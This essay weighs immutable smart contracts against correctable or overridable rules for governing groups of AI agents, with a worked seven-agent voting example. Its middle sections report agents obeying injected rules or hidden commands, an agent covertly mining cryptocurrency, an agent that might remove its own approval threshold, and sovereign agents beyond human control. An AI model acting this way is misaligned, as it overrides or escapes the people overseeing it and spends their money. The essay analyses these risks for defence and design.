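# Immutable smart contracts as coordination rules for AI agents: lessons from The DAO, Parity and governance attacks

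## Smart contracts, immutability and rules for groups of AI agents

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs exactly as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. An immutable smart contract is one whose code no one can change after deployment. For about a decade, people have used such contracts to hold money, run exchanges and count votes. Some designers now propose using them to set the rules by which groups of AI agents reach decisions. An agent here is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as paying an invoice or releasing software. Agents that share a budget need rules on how they vote, who does which task, how much they may spend and when a person takes over. If those rules are in an immutable contract, no agent, operator or intruder can rewrite them, but no one can fix mistakes in them either.

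### Blockchains and smart contracts

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many independent computers. Users send in transactions, the computers agree on their order, and each computer processes them in that order to update its copy. On some blockchains, of which Ethereum is the best known, a transaction can also run a program. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works on agents that use blockchains, stresses that this execution is deterministic, meaning every machine that runs a transaction gets the same result. Strangers can therefore check one another's work without trusting one another.

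The idea of a smart contract is older than any blockchain. Nick Szabo coined the term and wrote about it in 1994 and 1996, according to ethereum.org's primer, *Introduction to smart contracts*. He compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which gives a snack to anyone who puts in the right money, without a shopkeeper. The site's guide for developers, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*, implements a vending machine as a short program. The contract starts with 100 cupcakes and records the address that deployed it as its owner. Anyone can buy a cupcake for one ether, Ethereum's currency, but only the owner can refill the stock.

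The developers' guide defines a smart contract as code plus data at one address on the chain. It has a balance, as a user's account does, but no user controls it. People can only call the functions in its code, and it runs only when someone sends a transaction.

Once a contract is on the chain, its code is part of the ledger that every computer on the network holds, and the chain's ordinary rules provide no way to patch it. If someone edited the code on one machine, its results would differ from everyone else's and the other computers would reject them. The effects of a transaction are just as hard to reverse. Hinkes (2021), in the law article *The Limits of Code Deference*, explains that a court can order a person to stop a contract, but many contracts contain no function that would let that person do so.

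### What can still change around fixed code

An immutable contract's code cannot change, but its stored data can. In the cupcake contract, every purchase changes the stock figure. Stored data can also include more important information, such as the list of who may vote. If the contract has a function for editing that list, whoever may call it controls the vote, even though the code never changes.

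A contract can also call other contracts, and the results depend on them. Developers use such calls to build upgradeable contracts, which keep one permanent address and pass each call to code that a named party can replace. A contract cannot look up facts from outside the chain, such as a price or delivery date, so it similarly relies on an oracle, a service that supplies this data, and acts on whatever it receives.

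A blockchain identifies a user only by a cryptographic key, a secret with which the user signs transactions. Algithami describes this kind of authority as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it can use it, as with cash. If an owner sells the key or a thief copies it, the contract will accept transactions signed by anyone who has it. The cupcake contract has no function for naming a new owner, so if the owner loses the key, nobody can refill the machine again.

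Even the chain's own rules can change, because the operators of the computers that run it can install different software. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's operators did this to undo an attack that had drained roughly $50 million in ether from The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts. Such a change is called a hard fork, and it splits the chain if some participants refuse it. Some did refuse, and they continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. The objectors appealed to the slogan "code is law", as Morris (2016) reported at the time in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*.

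### "Code is law": two different claims

The phrase comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, who used it differently. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, compared "West Coast Code", written by the software industry, with the code that Congress writes, and observed that software already regulates people. Lessig (2000), in *On liberty in cyberspace*, illustrated this with the internet's basic protocols, which move data without identifying who sent it or what it contains. This made it hard for governments to censor speech online or stop illegal copying.

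Lessig did not think this situation was permanent or good in itself. Programmers could add systems for checking identity, and their design would matter. One system might confirm only that a visitor is an adult, while another might also reveal the visitor's name, address and citizenship. Because people make these choices when they write software, he concluded that citizens should question its design as they question legislation.

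More than twenty years later, Lessig explained the idea with cigarettes in an interview published in Spanish translation as *¿El código sigue siendo ley?* (Dávila, De Filippi and Lessig, 2023). A government that wants less smoking can tax tobacco, pay for advertisements that shame smokers, or require less nicotine in each cigarette. The last of these changes the "code" of the cigarette. In Lessig's scheme, code constrains behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets.

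The founders of The DAO took the phrase much further. Their website promised an organisation that ran on "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", as quoted in Gerard's *The DAO*, a hostile but detailed account. Under their terms, which Hinkes reprints, no description of the contract could add to or alter the obligations in its code. By that reasoning, a person who finds an unexpected way to withdraw money has simply used the contract. According to the general theory, as DL News summarises it, any activity on blockchain software is permissible as long as it follows the logic of the code.

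Ethereum Classic (2016) announced itself with a declaration that the blockchain "represents absolute truth", but not all of its supporters went that far. A month later, Arvicco (2016) offered a more careful reading on the same site, in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*. He wrote that "code is law" means that executions on the chain are final, and that it has nothing to do with contract or criminal law. He compared it to gravity. A man who pushes a piano out of a window breaks no law of physics, but he can still go to prison if it kills someone below.

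Arvicco's version is compatible with Lessig's, since both describe what software makes possible, but neither implies that the code's outcome is the legitimate one. Software can let a user do something without entitling them to do it, just as a broken lock lets a burglar in without giving him permission. Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes make this argument in legal terms in *We Need to Stop Confusing Code for Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a rule is legally binding only if it traces back to a source the legal system recognises, such as a statute. Code does not meet that test merely by running successfully. If anything, Lessig's reasoning counts against the blockchain claim. People wrote the code and could have written it differently, so its results need a justification like any other human decision. Lessig told Dávila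 and colleagues that he felt a little guilty when he heard defendants in cryptocurrency cases cite his phrase, and that code is law but not the only law.

A better defence of the blockchain claim rests on consent. People who read the rules and joined anyway may have agreed to accept the results, which Hinkes calls "code deference". But in that case the outcome's authority comes from the agreement, and an agreement can have exceptions. Members of MetaCartel Ventures, a fund that runs partly on smart contracts, promised not to sue over what the contracts did, but the fund treated "exceptional" outcomes as errors to be settled through an internal dispute procedure. Hinkes thinks that, without major legal reform, probably no drafting of code or legal terms can rule out lawsuits altogether.

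Judges ruled for the defendants in two American criminal cases about exploited code, but neither ruling rested on the idea that whatever the code allows is lawful. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge threw out the fraud and manipulation convictions of Avraham Eisenberg, who had taken about $110 million from the trading platform Mango Markets. Prosecutors have appealed. In November 2026 another judge acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had exploited Ethereum's transaction-ordering software to obtain $25 million. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), prosecutors in both cases failed to prove a material false statement, which the wire fraud statute requires. By contrast, in a civil case cited on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a court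 treated the participants in bZx DAO as a general partnership after a $55 million hack, which left each of them personally liable for the loss.

### Rules for groups of agents, and a worked example

Most definitions of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, have it that contract code sets the rules by which people deal with one another, as the encyclopaedia entry *Decentralised autonomous organisation* notes. The proposal for AI keeps the contract and puts agents where the people were. The rules in question are coordination rules, and four kinds come up again and again:

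- A voting rule fixes how many agents must approve an action.
- A task-assignment rule decides which agent gets a job, for instance the first one free.
- A spending limit caps what an agent or the group may pay out in a given period.
- An escalation rule says when a decision leaves the agents and which person then makes it.

Developers can put all of these rules into an ordinary controlling program or into each agent's written instructions. Whoever runs the system can then edit the rules, and so might an agent with enough access. A smart contract, unlike instructions, can hold the money itself, so an agent that disregards its instructions still cannot spend without the votes. The central difficulty with this arrangement, according to Algithami, is that a language model's output can vary between runs on identical input, while the chain carries out exactly what it receives and offers no undo.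 A wrong transaction may therefore lose the money permanently, whereas a wrong answer from a weather service does little harm.

Take seven agents, A1 to A7, that look after a software product. They control a shared budget and the right to deploy new versions of the product. Any action needs five votes of the seven. If 24 hours pass without five approvals, the decision goes to one fixed human address, H. In pseudocode the rule reads:

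```
agents = {A1, A2, A3, A4, A5, A6, A7};  human = H     // fixed for good

propose(action):      only agents
    save action as open; start = now; approvals = none
approve(action):      only agents; only if open and under 24 hours old
    add caller to approvals                  // one vote per agent
    if approvals = 5: execute action; mark it closed
decide(action, yes):  only human; only if open and at least 24 hours old
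    if yes: execute action
    mark it closed
```

The rule resembles a multisignature wallet, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. *Introduction to smart contracts* gives three of five and four of seven as usual settings. If a decision needs *q* votes out of *n*, an attacker must control *q* voters to force an action through and *n* − *q* + 1 voters to block one. Raising the threshold from four of seven to five of seven makes capture harder but obstruction easier, because forcing an action then takes five voters instead of four and blocking one takes three instead of four. Under the escalation rule, however, three uncooperative or broken agents can only delay a decision for a day and send it to H.

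After 24 hours, the contract in the example begins to accept a call from H, but it does not notify anyone, so another system has to tell the person that a decision is waiting. The contract cannot check that a human holds the key to H, or that seven separate agents hold the other seven keys. It controls the budget directly because the money is in its own balance, but it controls deployment only through a server outside the chain, which must be set to release nothing without the contract's approval. The example also leaves out task assignment and spending limits, so five agents could spend the whole budget in a single action.

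### Tamper resistance and correctness

Immutability prevents anyone from altering a rule, but it does not ensure that the rule does what its authors meant. Tamper resistance and correctness are easy to confuse because "it will run exactly as written" sounds like a promise of both. In an essay that firmly defended finality, Arvicco acknowledged that there would always be mistakes, vulnerabilities and outcomes that nobody intended.

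Ethereum's own teaching example, a vending machine contract that sells cupcakes, shows that code can be safe from tampering and still be wrong. Customers pay ether into the contract, but the sample code has no function for withdrawing it. If a shopkeeper deployed the code as printed, sales would work and no one could tamper with it, but the ether would stay locked in the contract. The omission is harmless in a syntax lesson, but in a live contract it would be a correctness failure that the shopkeeper could not fix, because the deployed code is immutable.

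The seven-agent rule contains a subtler mistake. It was meant to let a person, H, settle deadlocks, which presumably meant splits among the agents. But the code counts only approvals and gives the agents no way to vote no. It therefore handles a proposal that six agents oppose the same way as one on which they are divided four to three, and sends both to H after 24 hours. One faulty agent could flood H with hopeless proposals. Worse, an intruder who held H's key and any one agent's key could propose anything, wait a day and approve it, and the other six agents could not stop it. The code has no typing errors, and a reviewer who compared it with the one-sentence description of the rule might well pass it.

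The named party could add a function for rejecting proposals if the contract were upgradeable. If it were immutable, the agents could still vote, five to two, to pay the whole budget into a new contract that has such a function, leaving the old code unchanged but in control of an empty account. However, five votes would also be enough to move the budget into a contract that contains no human address. The fixed rule binds the agents only while the money stays in the original contract, and the ten lines of code don't prevent them from moving it.

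## The case for coordination rules that no one can change

People who want coordination rules fixed for good argue that anyone who can correct a rule can also corrupt it. They add that agents make this danger worse, because agents hold passwords and keys, act faster than anyone can supervise and often deal with agents that belong to someone else. In *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of agents on a blockchain, Ruan and Zhang (2026) write, "An agent owned by another party cannot be prompt-constrained." A company can write instructions for its own agents but not for its supplier's.

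Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, an earlier working paper from the same foundation, calls this fault a "Logic Monopoly", in which the same agent can plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Popular frameworks for building groups of agents assign separate roles only in the agents' instructions, and nothing stops an agent from ignoring them. Ruan would put the separation into smart contracts, because a contract "does not merely describe what should happen—it is what happens".

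### Who might rewrite the rules

Suppose the rule for agents A1 to A7 (five votes to act, and a human decision by H after 24 hours) ran on a company server instead of in a contract. The company could lower the threshold from five votes to one, push a payment through and restore the old setting before anyone looked. If it also kept the logs, it could delete the evidence. Ruan argues similarly that when a group of firms shares one operator, each member has to trust that the operator's records are complete and unaltered, and that this trust weakens as the group grows or its members start to compete.

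An intruder who steals the administrator's password can do the same, and changing the required number of agents is easier than winning over five of them. Agents also increase the number of credentials worth stealing. Ruan cites a 2025 figure from Entro, a security vendor, of 144 machine credentials for every human one, counting access keys, tokens and service accounts.

The third possible culprit is an agent that can edit the settings that constrain it. Even without malice, an agent told to clear a backlog of releases might treat the five-vote threshold as an obstacle and, if it has write access to the server, remove it. Ruan draws the nearest real example from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers probed six agents that had email, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Harmful rules entered the system through an editable "constitution" file on GitHub,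 and about half of the downstream agents complied with them.

The experiment had only six agents, so half of those downstream is a handful at most. A constitution that nobody could edit would have closed only that one route. The agents might still have disobeyed it, and an attacker could have sent the same harmful rules by email. A check outside the agents would have limited the damage, because it refuses a forbidden payment or command whatever the agents have come to believe.

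Immutability does not, however, stop an attacker who obeys the rule. A thief with five of the seven agents' keys can spend the budget under any threshold up to five, whether or not the threshold can be changed. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) addresses a related attack, in which someone replaces the approved agent with an altered one that holds the same key. In its design, the agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which code it is running. The contract accepts a payment request only if that statement matches the approved code. But an approved agent can still read a deceptive invoice and vote to pay it.

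### Credible commitment

A promise is credible if its maker would gain nothing by breaking it later, or has no power to break it. Much of the case for immutable rules is that they make promises credible in the second way. Suppose firm X owns agents A1 to A4 and firm Y owns A5 to A7. Under the five-vote rule, X needs at least one of Y's agents to approve any spending, which is why Y is willing to contribute. But if X runs the server, it can lower the threshold to four votes as soon as Y's money arrives and spend it without Y's approval.

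Suppose Y pays in $100,000 and expects $120,000 back if the rule holds, and nothing if X rewrites it. If *p* is the chance of a rewrite, Y should join only when (1 − *p*) × 120,000 is more than 100,000, which means *p* must be below one in six. Even if Y trusts X, *p* includes the risk that X's next management or someone who steals X's password will rewrite the rule. An honest X may therefore lose Y's investment because it cannot prove that it will stay honest. X can gain Y as a partner by giving up its power to change the rule.

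But other parts of the contract can undermine this commitment. If H works for X, then X can use the escalation rule to spend the budget without any of Y's votes, so a permanent five-vote rule would protect Y very little. Both firms have to read the whole contract, including any outside code it calls, before they take reassurance from its permanence.

Ruan traces this reasoning to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and to economists who explain institutions as a way to lower transaction costs between strangers. One shared contract could also replace many separate agreements. If every pair of firms needs its own agreement, ten firms need 45 and a hundred need 4,950.

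In the same paper, Ruan concedes that a single company that owns all its agents does not need a blockchain, because an ordinary database with access controls does the job. Ruan considers a blockchain helpful for a small group of known firms, though other technology may be enough, and necessary only among thousands of agents with anonymous owners. Ruan still recommends one chain for all these cases, mainly because a company might later admit outsiders and would then have to move its whole system. This reason is about convenience. A company with seven agents of its own is not making a commitment to anybody, and it can stop those agents from changing their own settings by denying them write access.

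Credible commitment also doesn't require total immutability. Y only needs to know that X cannot change the rule alone. A rule that changes only when X and Y both sign would protect Y just as well, and it would let them fix a mistake. Most published designs for agents allow some change of this kind, even when their wording suggests otherwise.

### What the proposals for agents fix

Ruan's own design begins with agents negotiating how to split a job into tasks. They compile the result into a smart contract, which the paper calls "machine law". The contract specifies the job's aims and deadline, the order of the tasks, the penalties for failure, and the agents, programs and data allowed for each task. Once on the chain, it does not route requests to anything off that list. In the paper's running example, a bank reconciles its euro and dollar accounts, and the program that reads the euro ledger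 can open only the tables named in the contract.

People keep a great deal of power over this machine law. A committee of humans writes the charter that every contract must respect. Agents can propose amendments after each round of work, through the same negotiation as before, but if they cannot agree, the committee may impose an answer or end the job. Every contract also contains emergency stops that give the human side "unconditional override authority". So the agents cannot change the rules while a job is running, but the people above them can. Ruan illustrates the design with a worked case but does not report an outside test, and says that the tables matching problems to remedies show internal coherence rather than external validation. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, and the design runs on a NetX blockchain with its own token, so the paper is partly an argument for its publisher's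 product.

The follow-up, by Ruan and Zhang, states the division more clearly, with contracts at three levels. People write the top two, which cover who may take part, what the system is for and how voting works, and agents cannot change them. Agents write the lowest level, which sets budgets, deadlines and quality standards for particular tasks. Ruan and Zhang summarize this by saying that agents control what work gets done but not the rules under which they are evaluated. They call the top level "immutable" but say in the same sentence that human principals can modify it. The principals do so through an Override Panel, which can freeze operations, punish owners and amend the constitution.

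That makes the panel the obvious target, so the design tries to protect it. The panel has at least five members, and preferably seven. The rules bar anyone connected with a participating agent and require each member to put up a stake that a two-thirds vote can confiscate. An attacker would have to bribe four members of a panel of five, each of whom has staked a fifth of the value at risk, so the bribes would cost about 80 per cent of that value. Ruan and Zhang call such bribery economically irrational. But by their figures, an attacker who could take everything would still keep about a fifth of it after paying the bribes, so the stakes deter only attackers who would gain less than the bribes cost.

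Ruan and Zhang also preregistered an experiment to test the central claim. It would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the full system, and add a voting bloc of five colluding agents halfway through. One prediction is that agents will break fewer rules when contracts enforce them than when instructions do, and they say that finding no difference would refute it. But the paper lists the main language model as undecided, so it has no results yet.

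*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working protocol in which GPT-4 agents register with a contract under a public key and declare what they can do, for example "Data Classification". For each task, the protocol scores the candidates on reputation, fit and current workload. An agent that lacks a required skill tag is refused. In a 50-round simulation, task completion rates and match quality improved, and agents began to specialise.

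The contract code fixes the procedure, but the reputations and workloads that feed it change all the time. The contract checks an agent's skills by comparing one list of labels with another, which does not test whether the agent is any good at classifying data. The program that evaluates finished work runs outside the chain, and whoever controls it can raise or lower an agent's reputation, which leads the scoring rule to send that agent more or less work. The simulation measured how well the scheme shares out tasks but did not test whether it resists deliberate manipulation.

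*AgentBound* fixes documents instead of code, without a blockchain. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a service between an agent and the outside world that checks each action before it happens. It consults the permissions the owner delegated, the owner's written "constitution" for the agent, and the website's description of what the action does and whether it can be reversed, then applies the strictest of the three. In one example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but version 3 of its constitution requires a review, so the launch waits for a person's approval.

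Each version of the constitution is signed and immutable, and the service finds it by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a word. The owner can issue a new version at any time, and an agent that works on a schedule picks it up before its next cycle. After every decision the service writes a signed receipt naming the version that applied, so an auditor can later repeat the decision and compare. This protects well against secret rewriting, because a changed rule leaves a trace, but it protects much less against an intruder. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody steals the owner's signing key or the service's. If someone stole the owner's key, the automatic refresh would deliver the thief's version to every scheduled agent on its next run. Kaul and colleagues have described a benchmark for the system and promise results in a later release.

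The most extreme case is the sovereign agent, which *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) defines as one that generates its own keys inside a trusted execution environment. Nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The paper calls this censorship resistance "turned to resist everyone". Such an agent can also support itself. *The Agent Economy* (2026) sketches a market in which agents bid for computing time from their own wallets and pay with what they earn. A version of this already exists in Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 and runs agents that hold their own money and social media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), no human can intervene to stop them.

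Both papers that describe Spore.fun are speculative design. They imagine agents outliving their owners, and neither recommends the arrangement for running a company's budget. They do show how much depends on who is locked out. Ruan and Zhang prevent agents from changing the rules but let people change them, whereas people cannot change a sovereign agent at all. Outsiders can control it mainly through money, since an agent that cannot pay for computing time stops. In a voting group, sovereign agents could be worse than ordinary ones. If three of the seven agents in the five-vote rule were sovereign and went wrong, their owners could neither repair nor replace them, and they could keep sending decisions to H for as long as the contract lasted.

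### Stolen administrator keys

A key that nobody can extract is also very hard to steal, and key thefts are the best evidence for removing the power to change rules. In May 2026 an attacker created 5.4 trillion units of a token belonging to Stake DAO, a platform operating since 2021 in decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of financial services built from smart contracts. Protos' *Stake DAO hit by hack as DeFi security confidence hits new low* attributes this to the apparent theft of a private key. According to Blockaid, a firm that monitors blockchains, the key belonged to the account that had deployed the token's contract and could still configure it. The attacker used the key to give a malicious contract the right to create tokens, then sold some of them for 44 ether. The profit was only about $91,000, presumably because the market for the token ran out of money.

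On this account, the attacker did not need a flaw in the code. The contract had a function for changing who could create tokens, and it accepted calls from the authorized key. Without that function, the attacker could not have granted the right to create tokens. Giving a "trusted" party the power to edit the agents' voting rule creates the same vulnerability.

People in the industry disagree about how typical this is. Hours before the theft, Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard contract code and audits other projects' code, wrote that he considered all of DeFi "unsafe". He argued that "superhuman" coding agents now threaten even the most established platforms. Marc Zeller, a former delegate at Aave, one of the platforms Aráoz named, called the post "moronic". He said most losses come from "bad parameter configuration, collateral blow up and poor opsec", meaning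 careless security practice. A developer known as banteg, who works on the platform Yearn, accepted that one small mistake can be fatal, but said that "privileged role or key compromises or configuration errors" dominate recent attacks.

None of the three gives figures in the remarks Protos quotes, so their claims are the impressions of well-placed people with reputations at stake. Zeller's and banteg's accounts support immutability less than they appear to, because only careless security and stolen privileges count clearly in its favour. An immutable contract would preserve a badly chosen parameter, and a collapse in the value of collateral comes from outside the code. Aráoz's argument counts against immutability, since nobody could patch an immutable contract after a coding agent found a hole in it.

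Even a reliable total for "private key thefts" would combine two kinds of theft. Some stolen keys, like the one at Stake DAO, can change a contract's rules, and these would be useless against an immutable contract. Others, like those of the seven agents, can only spend funds, and a thief can use them just as well under fixed rules. Attackers can also exploit the way a contract gets outside data. In March 2026 one took $175,000 from Stake DAO's rewards programme through a mechanism for updating an oracle, though most of the money came back. A contract that depends on outside data has this weakness whether or not anyone can edit its code.

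### A fixed rule keeps its mistakes

One objection is that tamper resistance also prevents anyone from correcting a bad rule. If the rule is editable, Y risks a rewrite by X or by a thief, which has probability *p*. Making the rule unchangeable removes that risk, but it exposes Y to faults that someone would otherwise have repaired in time. Let *r* be the probability of such a fault. It excludes faults that do their damage before anyone can react, because an editable rule would not have helped with those. If Y would lose everything in either kind of failure, and the two are rare enough not to overlap much, the unchangeable rule is the better choice when *p* is larger than *r*. The Stake DAO theft is evidence that *p* can be substantial, but it provides no information about *r*.

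Defenders of fixed rules mostly answer by trying to make *r* small, fixing as little as possible. Ruan keeps the agents' reasoning and data processing off the chain and uses the ledger for agreements, identities, payments and rulings. A short rule is easier to read and has fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed. But the seven-agent rule is only about ten lines long, and it still gave the agents no way to vote no.

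Contracts can also be checked before deployment. Ruan proposes that specialised agents apply formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification, and that every contract be screened against the human charter before it goes live. Ruan acknowledges that agents that write contract code concentrate trust. Ruan and Zhang build contracts only from standard templates, then automatically check that every parameter matches the proposal the agents approved. These methods catch errors in turning a decision into code, but they don't catch a poor decision.

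The last reply is migration, in which developers publish a better contract and users move to it if they choose. The old contract stays unchanged, so the original commitment still holds for anyone who prefers its terms. Migration suits contracts in which each participant has a separate balance and can withdraw it alone.

A shared budget is harder to move, because all of it has to move together. Under the seven-agent rule, five votes are enough to move it, so any five agents who agreed could always escape the rule. The designers could require all seven votes, which would protect each member from the others, but then one broken agent or lost key would keep the money under the faulty rule.

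## The case for rules that can be corrected or overridden

Critics of immutable rules want someone to be able to fix a faulty rule in place, so that nobody has to move the money to escape it. They disagree about who that should be. Some would let an accountable operator, such as the company that runs the agents, change the rules at will. Customers, courts or the operator's own board can punish it if it abuses this power. Others would make a small core of rules permanent, allow slow amendments to the rest, and give a few people a narrow emergency power to stop the agents.

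Companies already run most of their software the way the first school describes. The second school developed around blockchains. However, Elem and Talmon (2026) observe in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that many blockchain services that claim to run on immutable rules also contain emergency powers to freeze accounts or halt payments.

### No rule foresees every case

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what happens in every possible case. *AI and the law* (2024) uses the sale of a used van to explain why it is sensible to sign such contracts. The buyer, Quincy, can pay a lawyer to write down what happens if the battery dies within 30 days, or if he falls behind on his payments. Each clause may prevent a later dispute with the seller, Genevieve. But each further clause deals with something more complicated and costs more to write, so at some point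 Quincy does better to deal with the remaining problems only if they arise.

The seven-agent rule has a gap of this kind. If firm Y leaves the project, its agents A5 to A7 keep their votes, because the code has no function for removing an agent. X's four agents can't reach five votes alone, but the smart contract keeps applying the five-vote rule, so every payment waits 24 hours and then goes to H. If an ordinary contract didn't cover Y's departure, X and Y would negotiate or ask a judge.

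Economists also use the term "residual right of control" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Under an immutable contract, almost nobody holds this right. H has a small part of it, since H can approve a payment the agents did not agree on, but H cannot remove Y's agents from the list. The first school would give the whole right to the operator, and the second would divide it among several parties.

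*Smart Contract Templates* (2016) raised an early version of this objection, warning that agreements launched as tamper-proof code "could not be varied". It preferred agreements that run as code but can still be enforced by courts in the usual way. It added that a blockchain can enforce only obligations under the network's control, which excludes most of the physical world. A court can give orders about things off the chain, such as the server that releases the seven agents' software.

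### Unpredictable agents and final payments

Gaps in the rules matter more when the parties behave unpredictably. Algithami points out that language models cope well with ambiguity and new situations but fail in ways that are hard to predict or fully prevent. A rule written today therefore has to govern behaviour its writers have not seen, and the blockchain will make the results final.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes three mishaps that illustrate the problem. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but instead sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being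 told to.

Marino and Juels argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency create three new kinds of harm:

- Autonomy means that it may be very hard to stop an agent from using a blockchain for harmful ends, because no bank or government controls the chain, and just as hard to reverse what it has done.
- Anonymity means that an agent can hide harmful activity behind accounts that carry no real names, so that people cannot trace the activity to the agent or may not notice it at all.
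- Automaticity means that an agent can more easily attract suppliers and accomplices, because a smart contract pays them automatically and they need not trust whoever set it up.

In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract stays on the chain and can go on collecting money from victims. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent wrote it. If the agent uses the proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime, the contract will pay whoever commits it, perhaps long after the agent has stopped running.

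This position paper supports its claim that the harms are new with reasoning and anecdotes instead of measurements. Marino and Juels concede that the properties their argument relies on have gaps: exchanges can identify customers who turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, issuers can freeze some tokens, and some contracts contain escape hatches. They would widen these gaps for agents with spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and kill switches in contracts.

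They are mostly concerned with agents that use contracts as tools, whereas the coordination proposal puts a contract in charge of the agents. Anonymity is a smaller worry if two known firms register seven known keys. Autonomy and automaticity remain concerns, because any five agents could vote to fund a harmful contract and neither firm could take the money back. But a power to amend the voting rule would not have returned Lobstar Wilde's tokens, and only a check or a delay before the payment could have helped.

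Algithami recommends five layers of protection. The fourth limits how fast an agent can spend, requires extra approval for unusual transactions, and includes circuit breakers, which halt execution when something looks wrong. Algithami also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. An attacker who has manipulated an agent can have it send a human approver many harmless requests, until the approver accepts them without reading, and then slip in a payment to a different address.

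### Why someone must be able to stop the agents

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the button is the easy part, and that the law must also settle who may press it, on what evidence, and when the system may restart. Perez gives the example of a man who fell and became trapped at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and the man died ten days later.

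Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of harm involving AI. The models classified about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained as having no way to stop the harm. For most economic and informational harms, nobody had the legal authority to intervene. When agents were involved, the technical means to intervene were usually missing. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, since harms that someone stopped early are less likely to be reported. Perez also examined forty laws and other governance instruments, and only seven contained binding requirements to provide a way to stop harm.

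Stopping one AI agent may leave the activity running elsewhere, because agents can hand tasks to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes that authorised overseers be able to halt a single action or a whole run, and that the system track every task an agent has delegated. It would give some of this authority to automated overseers, which can react faster than people, and it calls for a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

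*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a difficulty for the first school. When several organisations put agents into one environment, no single organisation can switch off all of them. Firm X can switch off A1 to A4, but not Y's agents. A shared contract with a stop function could block payments by all seven at once, so a blockchain can make agents easier to stop if the contract's designers include the function before deployment. The function would not stop an agent from sending emails or attacking a server, because neither needs the contract's permission.

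### Replaceable code

If the seven-agent rule were an upgradeable contract, a vote would pass through these steps:

1. An agent sends its vote to the contract's permanent address.
2. The contract there has no voting function. It looks up, in its stored data, the address of a second contract that contains the voting code.
3. The first contract runs that code with an instruction called `delegatecall`. The borrowed code then works on the first contract's data and money, as if it were part of the first contract.
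4. The borrowed code records the vote at the permanent address and, if it is the fifth, pays out from the balance there.

To change the rule, a named party replaces the address that the first contract looks up in step 2, without editing any code. The old voting contract still exists, but the permanent address no longer uses it. For example, to remove Y's agents after Y leaves, X could publish a new voting contract without them and point the permanent address at it.

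Whoever holds the upgrade key can, without anyone else's approval, point the permanent address at new code in a single transaction, which takes seconds on Ethereum. A thief with the key could just as quickly point it at code that sends the whole balance to the thief. Honest upgrades can also go wrong, because the borrowed code finds its data by position. If a new version reads the vote threshold from a position where the old one stored something else, it will get the wrong number.

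Developers can limit the damage by making only part of a system replaceable. The permanent contract might set a fixed limit on daily withdrawals and use a replaceable contract only to check whether the agents have approved a payment. This works only if the permanent contract uses an ordinary call, because code it runs through `delegatecall` can overwrite its data and spend its money regardless of the limit.

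### Timelocks

A timelock forces a delay between the approval of a change and its execution. An authorized proposer sends the exact change to the timelock contract, which stores it with the earliest time it can take effect. During the delay, anyone can read the change, and a party with the right to cancel can delete it. After the delay, someone sends another transaction, and the contract makes the change only if it matches the stored version. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, to give operators and regulators time to respond.

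The delay works only if the timelock itself holds the upgrade right. Anyone who keeps a separate upgrade key can skip the wait. The length of the delay should also change only through the timelock, since otherwise an attacker could first shorten it to zero.

The delay before a change takes effect is usually hours or days, and nobody, honest or not, can speed it up. A thief with the proposer's key can propose a hostile change, but it is public during the delay, so others can cancel it or withdraw their money. If nobody is watching, the delay only postpones the attack. A thief with the cancelling key can't make changes but can cancel every proposed repair.

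The delay also makes urgent repairs riskier, because announcing a repair shows attackers where the fault is and gives them the whole delay to exploit it.

### Pause functions

A pause function is much simpler. The contract stores a value, either "running" or "paused", and some functions, such as the one that makes payments, check it first and do not run if it is "paused". A named party can change the value in one transaction. Designers choose which functions check it, so a pause can block payments while still letting agents vote or members withdraw.

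A thief with only the pause key cannot take any money but can stop the agents from working and demand a ransom to let them resume. A pause also cannot stop an attack that starts and finishes within a single transaction, because nobody has time to react.

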